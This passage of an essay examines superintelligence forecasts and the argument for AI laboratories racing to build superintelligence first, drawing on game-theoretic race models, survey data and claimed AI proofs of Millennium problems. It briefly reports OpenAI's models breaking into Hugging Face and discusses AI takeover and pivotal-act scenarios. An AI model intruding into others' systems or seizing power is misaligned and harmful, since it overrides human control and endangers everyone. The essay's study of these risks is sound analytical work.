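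The Lean and Mathlib communities certified on 21 November that the code from Alpöge's team proves the Riemann hypothesis itself, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported four days later that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed this. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium problem, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026). The listing is little evidence against the proof, because Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

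There are two separate claims about the Navier–Stokes equations. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can reach a singularity (unrelated to the technological one), meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The proof allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. Clay's official problem permits this, since proving any one of four statements would settle it and two of them include a force. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved those two. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof an AI had found so far, "if the result holds up to further scrutiny".

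On 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed the stronger result, that a fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. This claim is much less secure. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that nobody outside the team had checked it, and the team had still not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

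How people and AI divide the work matters as much as whether the result is correct. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose to start from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov used calculus in a way that fails for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced that part with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude then supplied crucial steps, including how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI relied on persistence for Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and reached a solution after 88 hours. Translating it into Lean took another 17 hours.

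A third Millennium problem shows where such methods may stop working. It concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. On 10 November, five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted an AI proof of the first half of the problem, that the theory is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no such work to build on for the second half, the mass gap, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". People's guesses about AI and mathematics have been unreliable this year, and his may be wrong too. If AI soon proves the mass gap, it will be much harder to argue that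 AI only completes programmes that people began.

Patel thinks AI research suits AI for the same reasons that mathematics does. Persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields help in both, and he argues that a computer can check the answers in both. He calculates that an automated researcher working at ten times human speed, without nights or weekends off, would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a person.

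AI research is only partly like mathematics. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but testing a new way to train AI may take weeks on thousands of chips, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. Because AI research is still much closer to mathematics than running a school is, the mathematics results are fairly good evidence that a superhuman AI researcher may be near, but weaker evidence about TED-AI.

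Mathematics has a small version of the same gap, because no software can grade how well a proof explains its result. Alpöge has a machine-written draft of the Riemann argument, more than 250,000 pages long, which he considers unreadable. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Claude found steps that Lean could check, but it has not produced an account that mathematicians can learn from.

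### Doubts about language models

Other sceptics doubt the technology itself. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy (2026) reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He argues that text contains too little about how the physical world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through her eyes as the largest models get from text. He would rather build systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions.

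LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate, because a language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004 per cent. On this reasoning, a correct proof of 17 million lines should be impossible. But the calculation assumes that the model never notices its mistakes, whereas Lean rejected every faulty step, so Claude could try again. The argument therefore applies only where nothing catches the errors, which depends on whether a computer can mark the task.

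Marcus has argued for years that neural networks copy patterns in their training data and fail on cases unlike those they have seen. He thinks reliable AI will have to combine them with older, rule-based software. The Riemann proof gives him some support, because Lean's checker is that kind of software. But if the combination he recommends can already prove the Riemann hypothesis, his argument is no longer a reason to expect slow progress in fields that have clear rules. It is still a reason to expect slow progress in other fields, such as management and diplomacy, where nobody has written a checker like Lean's.

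Superintelligence could arrive soon even if LeCun and Marcus are right that language models cannot become superintelligent. Language models good enough to automate AI research could discover a different kind of system that can. To rule out superintelligence soon, LeCun and Marcus would also have to show that language models cannot do that research, which has become harder to believe over the past year.

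### From capable AI to a changed world

If TED-AI is built, the enthusiasts whom Williams describes expect it to change the world very quickly, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades. They call AI a "normal" technology in the way that electricity and the internet are, so it could still be enormously important.

Their argument depends on separating invention, application and adoption. A laboratory can invent a better model in months. Companies take longer to turn it into reliable products for particular purposes, and people take longer still to reorganise their work around them. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years later, once they had rebuilt their factories around many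 small motors and trained people to work in them.

Applying AI takes time even when a model seems to work well, as an example from medicine shows. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use. It relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. However fast AI research became, exposing these problems would still have required a trial on real patients.

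In January, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu* quoted Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, on the "enormous inertia" of the real world. He also said that many people had pushed their timelines back over the previous year. The inertia remains, although that trend has since reversed.

An obvious reply is that TED-AI, unlike electricity, could redesign factories itself. By definition it would be better than top experts at designing products, training staff and managing the change. If old firms were too slow, new firms run largely by AI could take their customers. There are signs of fast adoption in software, where Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) observed in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" within months. But programmers work on computers and can undo most mistakes, unlike a drug company that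 has poisoned a patient. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients and trials account for six of them, an AI that did everything else instantly would still need six years. Laws on licensing and liability would add to the delay, at least while people can enforce them.

AI can also do harm without anyone adopting it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, though Hugging Face had not bought them or reorganised its work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger as a forecast of economic growth than as a reason to think there is plenty of time to prevent a disaster.

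Smith accepts that AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, but in his November 2026 essay he doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. He argues that technologies don't usually raise productivity smoothly. Once a technology is useful enough for an industry to adopt it, productivity in that industry jumps, and then the effect is over. Smith cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines, and calls these jumps "little local Singularities". Steady progress in AI would also bring many of them, so he isn't sure what an intelligence explosion would add.

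Faster AI research would probably make more industries change at the same time. If 100 industries each need five years to reorganise once AI is good enough, and two reach that point each year, about ten will be reorganising at any time. Workers who lose their jobs in those ten can look for work in the other ninety. If all 100 reach that point in the same year, the whole economy has to reorganise at once, and displaced workers have no stable industry to move to. Each industry goes through the same change in both cases. Smith is right that steady progress could transform the economy, but the speed still matters to the people living through it.

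He also argues that slowing AI down would achieve little. If progress ran at half its present rate, an explosion due in 2028 would arrive in about 2030, and one due in 2032 in about 2037. He thinks alignment research would fall behind once an explosion began, however many years researchers had to prepare. That conclusion is too quick, because two to five years is a long time in a field where the leading forecasts have moved by three years in three months. A delay also need not have a fixed length. Christiano wants a pause that lasts until alignment and security are much better. Smith does not believe anyone could arrange a complete halt, but this is more an objection to the plan's political feasibility than to its reasoning.

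### The current forecasts

Many public statements about superintelligence are too vague to compare. Common Dreams reported in late November that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written "Superintelligence is arriving", and that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein had written that there was no risk of it coming. Neither claim includes a date or probability.

The table lists more informative forecasts. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks about two kinds of general AI. The "weakly general" system has to pass a few tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger version has to pass a two-hour interrogation by expert judges and assemble a model car with a robot. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, most recently in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who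 have published AI research.

| Forecaster and date of answers | Milestone | Conditions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | None stated separately | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026, as Zvi reports | Takeover by AI | Progress stays on its present course | Possible within 6–12 months |
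| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | None stated | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", with robotics | None | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 |
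| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues without major disruption | Median 2042 |

The AI Futures forecast changed because of an assessment by METR, which Lifland and colleagues take to imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Keeping only the runs of their model that match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027. Extending recent trends in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports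 of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

These methods agree fairly well, but most of them use evidence from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. A result that a model gave less than a 4 per cent chance is a good reason to doubt the model, and also some reason to doubt the result. If Tadepalli is right that AI's direct help adds far less than METR supposes, the earliest of these dates are no longer justified.

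The group has also changed its mind more than once. In January, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034 and quoted Kokotajlo's own estimate as "around 2030". The two dates are not directly comparable because the group's members adjust their models' output before stating what they expect, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but these dates have gone back and forth by several years in a year and a half and could easily move again.

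### Why the dates are so far apart

Changing the wording of a question can move the answer by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For automating every *occupation*, the median was 2116. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation consists largely of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, so the 2042 in the table is only a rough guide. On Metaculus, the stronger definition adds about four years.

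Forecasts also depend on the deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's assessment, put the probability of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6 per cent. The same forecaster could consistently give a much higher probability for the end of that year, especially if they expected progress to accelerate.

The surveys' dates explain some of the remaining gap. AI Impacts collected its answers almost two years ago, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before the Navier–Stokes proof, the Riemann proof and METR's assessment. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR published. If the panel's experts moved as far, their median would be about 2047. They might move further, since they started with a later date, but probably not enough to close a gap of roughly twenty years.

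Differences in definition do not close the gap either. The panel's milestone is harder to reach than TED-AI in one way, because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and a single profession that is hard to automate could delay it for years. It is easier in another, because AI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional rather than the top experts. The panel is also more sceptical than its median of 2050 suggests. That median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considers 80 per cent likely, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is half of that, or 40 per cent.

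Most of the difference between the panel and AI Futures is therefore real disagreement. People who follow AI closely disagree much less about automated research. Lifland's group thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is more likely than not, while Zvi puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns against treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

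The larger dispute is about what success in research and on benchmarks implies for everything else. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, perhaps because she thinks high scores mean less than they seem to. Epoch considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI. A forecaster who discounts high scores would not have changed her timeline much when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, but she would change it if AI became good at work that no computer can grade, such as running a school or writing a novel worth reading.

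## The argument for building superintelligence before others do

Yudkowsky's principles of 2000 required a singularitarian to be willing to let other singularitarians develop AI first. Several founders of AI laboratories have since concluded instead that they should build superintelligence themselves because they consider it extremely dangerous. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will be built regardless may prefer to build it herself than to leave it to a reckless developer.

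### Four premises and five versions

The argument for building first has four premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely decide how it turns out.
3. We would do better than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. Our joining the race does not add more risk than it removes.

The argument depends on four premises and fails if any of them is false. If nobody else would build superintelligence, a developer who builds it creates the danger she fears. If being first has little effect on the outcome, or if she is no better than her rivals, winning achieves little. If her entry makes everyone hurry, the harm from competing may outweigh the benefit of winning. If each premise independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

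People who accept the argument disagree about what is wrong with the rivals. Some think the rivals are careless and would lose control of what they build, while others think they are malicious and would keep control of it to dominate everyone else. Still others worry that well-meaning rivals would impose the wrong values on the world. A more modest version of the argument does not require winning, because a company near the front can influence laws and set an example that others copy. Some people also apply the argument to countries, usually the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines this version and notes that it usually appeals to national self-interest, so it does not require that the winner be good for anyone else.

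These versions of the argument recommend different behaviour. A company that fears careless rivals should share its best safety methods with them, since using those methods would make them less careless. Sharing the same methods with a malicious rival may only make its weapon more reliable. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* lists several of these reasons and adds that researchers may need very capable models to learn how to make such models safe. It urges companies to state publicly which reasons they rely on and what observations would make them stop. Without such a statement, a company can switch to a new reason whenever events undermine the old one.

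### Whether someone would build it anyway

People have held back technologies they knew how to develop. In the 1970s, molecular biologists paused some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms until they had agreed on safety rules. Nobody is known to have cloned a human, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

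In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without seriously considering it. She argued that restraint does not always require a treaty, because scientists, regulators and the public in different countries can separately decide that something is a bad idea. She also questioned the comparison with an arms race. Winning an arms race makes a country safer, but if superintelligence would probably kill its builders, a country that understood this would have no reason to hurry.

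The restraint on human cloning is encouraging, but few people stood to make a fortune from cloning. Keep the Future Human, an essay that opposes building AGI, points out that AGI could replace workers outright. Wages are a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, so capturing even a small share of them would bring in trillions. Treaties can also fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

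A treaty on AI might be easier to verify, because training the largest models takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. But this advantage shrinks as software improves. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, as one 2024 estimate suggests, a system that costs $10 billion to train today would cost about $40 million in five years. A ban would have to become stricter every year to keep working.

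It is therefore plausible that someone will build superintelligence eventually. It is much less certain that anyone would build it soon if the leading developers stopped, because they are most of the likely builders. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen. China might take longer to build superintelligence alone than that gap suggests. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, warns that a competitor who has kept close by copying the leader's methods may not be able to overtake the leader.

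Saunders imagines joining the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, to stop Hitler from getting one first, as many scientists did. Eventually it became clear that Germany was not close, but the work continued and the United States used the bombs on Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned once the original reason for the project had gone. Albert Einstein, who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to pursue the bomb, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Saunders concludes that anyone who races should keep checking how close their rivals are and write down in advance what would make them stop.

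### Whether being first would decide the outcome

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let a company or country achieve "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough for this. Suppose AI develops through many small levels. A country with AI at level 30 might easily defeat one with AI at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leading country would have to find a way around its rival's nuclear weapons. It might also need large numbers of drones and other arms, which take time to manufacture however clever their designer is.

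Recent leads in AI capabilities have been short. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch's capabilities index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models have held the lead since then, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none held it for as long as 100 days.

The seven-week figure understates how long companies stay ahead, because a company's new model often replaces its own previous one as leader. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts a change of leader whenever a model beats the top score, even if the difference is too small to be statistically meaningful. The index covers only models with enough public test results, so nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead the best unreleased models are.

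Followers are not far behind either. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Epoch AI finds that the best of these were an average of four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026, or six months on a stricter test. The true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot practise on. But OpenAI had a lead of a year in 2023, and even that was not enough for it to dominate the world.

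The best reply is that self-improving AI could make a short lead far more valuable. In the earlier model of an intelligence explosion, with *r* at 1.4, the leader's software at first takes six months to double in efficiency, so a constant seven-week lead makes it only about 20 per cent more efficient than a rival's. By the time each doubling takes two weeks, the same lead makes it more than ten times as efficient. If *r* is 0.7, a seven-week lead gives a smaller advantage with each doubling. So whether being first would be decisive depends largely on whether there would be an intelligence explosion, which the evidence leaves open.

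Rivals would also respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, too low to stop a determined state from stealing a model. A rival that stole the leader's model would catch up immediately if it had the chips and skill to use it. Competitors can recover part of a lead more cheaply by training their own models on the leader's answers. A government that expected to lose everything might sabotage the leader's data centres or even fire missiles at them. Theft would help less during a very fast intelligence explosion, because a stolen model would be out of date within weeks. Sabotage would still work if the rival acted before the leader could defend itself.

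### Using the first system to stop all the others

If developers' leads over their rivals stay short, a careful developer who builds superintelligence first may achieve very little. A careless rival could build a dangerous superintelligence two months after the careful developer builds a safe one. The chance that somebody causes a catastrophe grows with every new developer. If 20 developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 64 per cent.

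Some people therefore add a step in which the winner uses her system to prevent anyone else from building one. AI safety researchers call this a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual example, which he does not offer as a practical plan, is using an AI to destroy the world's advanced AI chips. In a less dramatic version, the winner might use the system to design an inspection scheme and persuade governments to adopt it.

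The plan solves the problem of the careless rival in May, but it makes the first system much more dangerous. Its developer would have to give it enough power to defeat every other company and government, at a time when nobody had much experience controlling such a system. If it did not share her goals, she would have given it the means to take over the world.

A company's plan to disable its rivals' computers would also give those rivals a strong reason to attack first. A government that learned of the plan would not care much about the company's good intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the main risks of a race, and think it especially plausible when the leader cannot convincingly promise not to dominate the others. Having such a plan could make agreements harder to reach even if the company never carried it out.

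Finally, a pivotal act would let a few people make an irreversible decision for everyone without asking them. To prevent a tyrant from dominating the world, a developer would first need the power to dominate it herself. Governments could achieve the same result by agreeing to stop dangerous projects, with far more legitimacy and without trusting an untested superintelligence. Defenders of the plan reply that such an agreement may never come. But anyone who relies on this reply should be much more confident that governments will fail to agree than that she can control the machine.

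### Whether the developer would do better

*Keep the Future Human* observes that companies see themselves as responsible stewards of superintelligence, and nations as guardians against hostile powers. They cannot all be the safest choice. People who have spent years building something have a strong interest in believing it is good, and Saunders thinks even those who worked on its safety cannot be trusted to judge its dangers. He would involve people with no money or power at stake and ask independent reviewers to check the case for going ahead.

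Even honest people with no financial interest would tend to make the wrong decision. Suppose several groups could each start a project that affects everyone, and each estimates for itself whether the project would do good. The project goes ahead if just one group chooses to start it, so the most optimistic group decides, and that group has probably made the largest error. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They recommended that people in this position give some weight to the judgement of others who could have acted but chose not to.

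*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that the curse may apply to AI, and cites a study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020. If each of 72 groups had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, there would be a just over 50 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Most of the real programmes had nowhere near the money or chips to succeed, but the calculation shows that one group's restraint guarantees little. The curse is therefore also evidence that someone will build superintelligence anyway.

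A developer who sincerely believes she would do better than the rest may be mistaken. For example, ten equally careful groups might each estimate how much safer they are than average, with a typical error of 10 percentage points in either direction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest estimate will be about 15 points on average, even though the true difference is zero. If only the most confident group founds a company, its founders will sincerely believe that they are much safer than anyone else.

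Some developers may still be less dangerous than others. Some companies test their models more thoroughly, and outsiders can check some of what they do. But these differences matter only if careful people can control a superintelligence, and *Keep the Future Human* argues that no human institution could do so reliably. If the risk were 90 per cent with a careless developer and 88 per cent with a careful one, it would hardly matter which of them built superintelligence first.

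Several other dangers would remain even if a careful developer built superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that making AI follow its developers' intentions does not by itself stop the developers from misusing it, frightened rivals from starting a war, or people from gradually handing control to AI because their competitors are doing so.

### Whether joining adds more risk than it removes

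An example with numbers shows how much the argument requires. Suppose a developer thinks the risk of disaster is 15 per cent if she wins the race and 30 per cent if a rival does. She has a 25 per cent chance of winning, and by joining she adds δ percentage points to the risk whoever wins. If she stays out, the risk is 30 per cent. If she joins, it is

0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 30 + δ = 26.25 + δ

So joining helps only if δ is below 3.75 points. She believes she is twice as safe as her rivals, but she will probably lose, which removes most of this advantage. If she has overestimated her own safety and her true figure is 25 per cent, the limit falls to 1.25 points. Saunders suggests that an action that puts others at serious risk might need benefits about ten times as large as its harms, to allow for mistakes. By that standard, δ would have to be below 0.4 points even if all her estimates were right.

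The calculation also assumes that a rival would certainly build superintelligence if she didn't. If nobody else would, she raises the risk from zero to 15 per cent by building it. She therefore has to be more than 80 per cent sure that someone else would build it even if δ is zero, and about 90 per cent sure if δ is 2 points.

A company near the frontier might also make everyone safer without winning the race, by publishing safety research or supporting good laws. If this cut the risk by 2 points, the limit on δ would rise from 3.75 to 5.75. This is the most defensible version of the argument because it does not depend on being first, but it works only if the company uses its position this way and would have had less influence from outside the race.

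Suppose four developers all reason this way. Each thinks its own risk is 15 per cent and each rival's is 30 per cent, and each has a 25 per cent chance of winning. Every competitor after the first adds 2 points to the risk. Each developer calculates that its entry will remove 3.75 points of risk and add 2, so all four join.

At most one of the four developers can be right about everything. If one is, drawing lots and letting the winner build alone gives an average risk of 26.25 per cent, and the three extra competitors in a race raise it to 32.25. If all four are really at 30 per cent, racing raises the risk to 36. If all four are as safe as they believe and have only misjudged the others, racing raises it from 15 per cent to 21. Drawing lots is therefore safer in every case. Each developer can see this without doubting its own estimates, because the first case holds by its own figures. But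 they need a way to make sure that the losers keep their promise not to build.

It matters a great deal how much risk competition adds, but nobody has measured it. Competition can add risk in several ways. If it makes AI progress twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. It also encourages secrecy and tempts companies to skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competitors come to skip precautions.

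In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's ability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and the team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity is 0 if teams don't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster.

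Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/*µ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning already, and in that case its project is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

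*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* at 2, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to show the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2. At that value, ability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's ability is known | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
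|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them. To the researchers' surprise, it also becomes more likely when teams know more about their own or their rivals' abilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But extra teams make disaster less likely if ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, because the winner is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

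With *µ* at 2, adding a fifth team to a race of four raises the chance of disaster by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on enmity and knowledge. Even the smallest increase is above the 3.75-point limit in the example, so the harm from one more competitor could easily be larger than the benefit. These figures are not estimates of the real δ, because nobody knows the real values of *µ* and *e*, and because every team in the model makes its choice in the same way, which rules out an unusually careful newcomer.

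The model also shows how believing the argument for building first can raise the risk of disaster. Enmity measures how much a team would mind a rival's success, so a developer who believes that a rival would use superintelligence to impose tyranny has an enmity close to 1. If five teams that don't know their own or each other's ability come to believe this about one another, and enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster triples from 20 to 60 per cent, even if they are all wrong. Fear of a careless rival doesn't count as enmity, because it is fear that the rival will fail.

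The argument about countries also depends mainly on how bad a rival's victory would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. They think a race is so dangerous that each country should get only 1 point if both race. On these numbers, a country that is certain its rival will race should still race too, because 1 is more than 0. The conclusion changes only if mutual racing is worth less than 0, meaning that a country would rather lose to its rival than share a high risk of extinction.

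In practice, a rival can change its behaviour in response to what others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, and the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. The economists assume that the companies care only about their own profits, so companies that also cared about the public would find it easier to slow down.

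In this model, slowing down is safer for a company that can see whether its rival has slowed down too. If a company can hide its latest advances for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so cheating becomes more tempting. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing a rival's strength can make a race more reckless, because the teams in their model choose only once and can't make agreements.

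*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies in which stopping is permanent. Each company would like to stop if the other does, but thinks the other might be the type that never stops. If they trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes, even if neither is that type. So a company that enters because it assumes its rivals will never stop may help cause the race it fears.

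A little experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, more profitable kind that built up a risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers attribute the unsafe choices to how the players began, what their opponents did and fear of falling behind, as well as to a taste for risk. The volunteers put only themselves at risk, whereas a company that builds an uncontrollable superintelligence endangers everyone. That difference might make real developers more cautious, or less cautious if they ignore the harm to others.

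### If superintelligence is decades away

All four premises look different if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right that AGI will most likely arrive around 2050. Over that time, computing would get cheaper and more groups could afford to try building superintelligence, so someone would be more likely to succeed eventually. But governments would also have decades to negotiate, inspect data centres and learn how to enforce an agreement, which makes it harder to claim that nothing could stop its development.

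Being ahead today would matter much less. A lead of seven weeks or even a year in 2026 is almost no help in predicting who will be ahead in 2050. A developer can be even less sure that her company will still be the careful one, because by then it will probably have different managers, owners and staff, who may not share her values. If her company's chance of winning falls from 25 to 5 per cent, the limit on δ in the example falls from 3.75 points to 0.75. If its safety advantage also shrinks from 15 points to 5, the limit falls to 0.25.

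The harm from joining the race might also shrink, since researchers would have more time to make up for a few lost months. *To regulate or not* (2019), a study of how developers might behave in a race, models early and late arrival separately by changing the number of steps needed to win. A long race gives competitors more chances to observe and respond to each other, but it also gives those who skip precautions more time to get ahead.

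If superintelligence is far off, developers also have time to wait. A developer who expects it in 25 years can spend ten of them on safety research and international agreements, and still join the race if those efforts fail. One who expects it in two years has to decide almost immediately whether to join. Anyone who expects superintelligence too soon will therefore tend to overestimate the case for building it first.

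## What the founders of AI laboratories said and did

A founder's public statements are weak evidence of why she is building superintelligence. She may well mean it when she says she wants to keep it out of worse hands, but she would have good reason to say so even if she mainly wanted money, fame or power, because the claim appeals to recruits and regulators.

A founder's behaviour is strong evidence of a motive only if founders with other motives are much less likely to behave that way. Suppose every sincere founder praises safety in public, and so do four in five insincere ones. Praise then raises the odds that a founder is sincere by a factor of only 1.25. If 30 per cent of sincere founders would cancel a valuable product over a safety problem, but only 1 per cent of insincere ones would, then cancelling one raises the odds by a factor of 30.

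Private messages are usually better evidence of a founder's motives than public ones, though people also write them to persuade. Founding documents show which commitments a founder was willing to be held to. A promise is stronger evidence if making it requires some sacrifice, and strongest if she keeps it after the sacrifice has become large. A founder can also have mixed motives, such as sincerely fearing a rival while enjoying the thought of beating him.

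A developer's motives are relevant to the argument for building first, because its third premise, that she would do better than her rivals, is partly a claim about her character. But the argument isn't false just because a greedy person makes it.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

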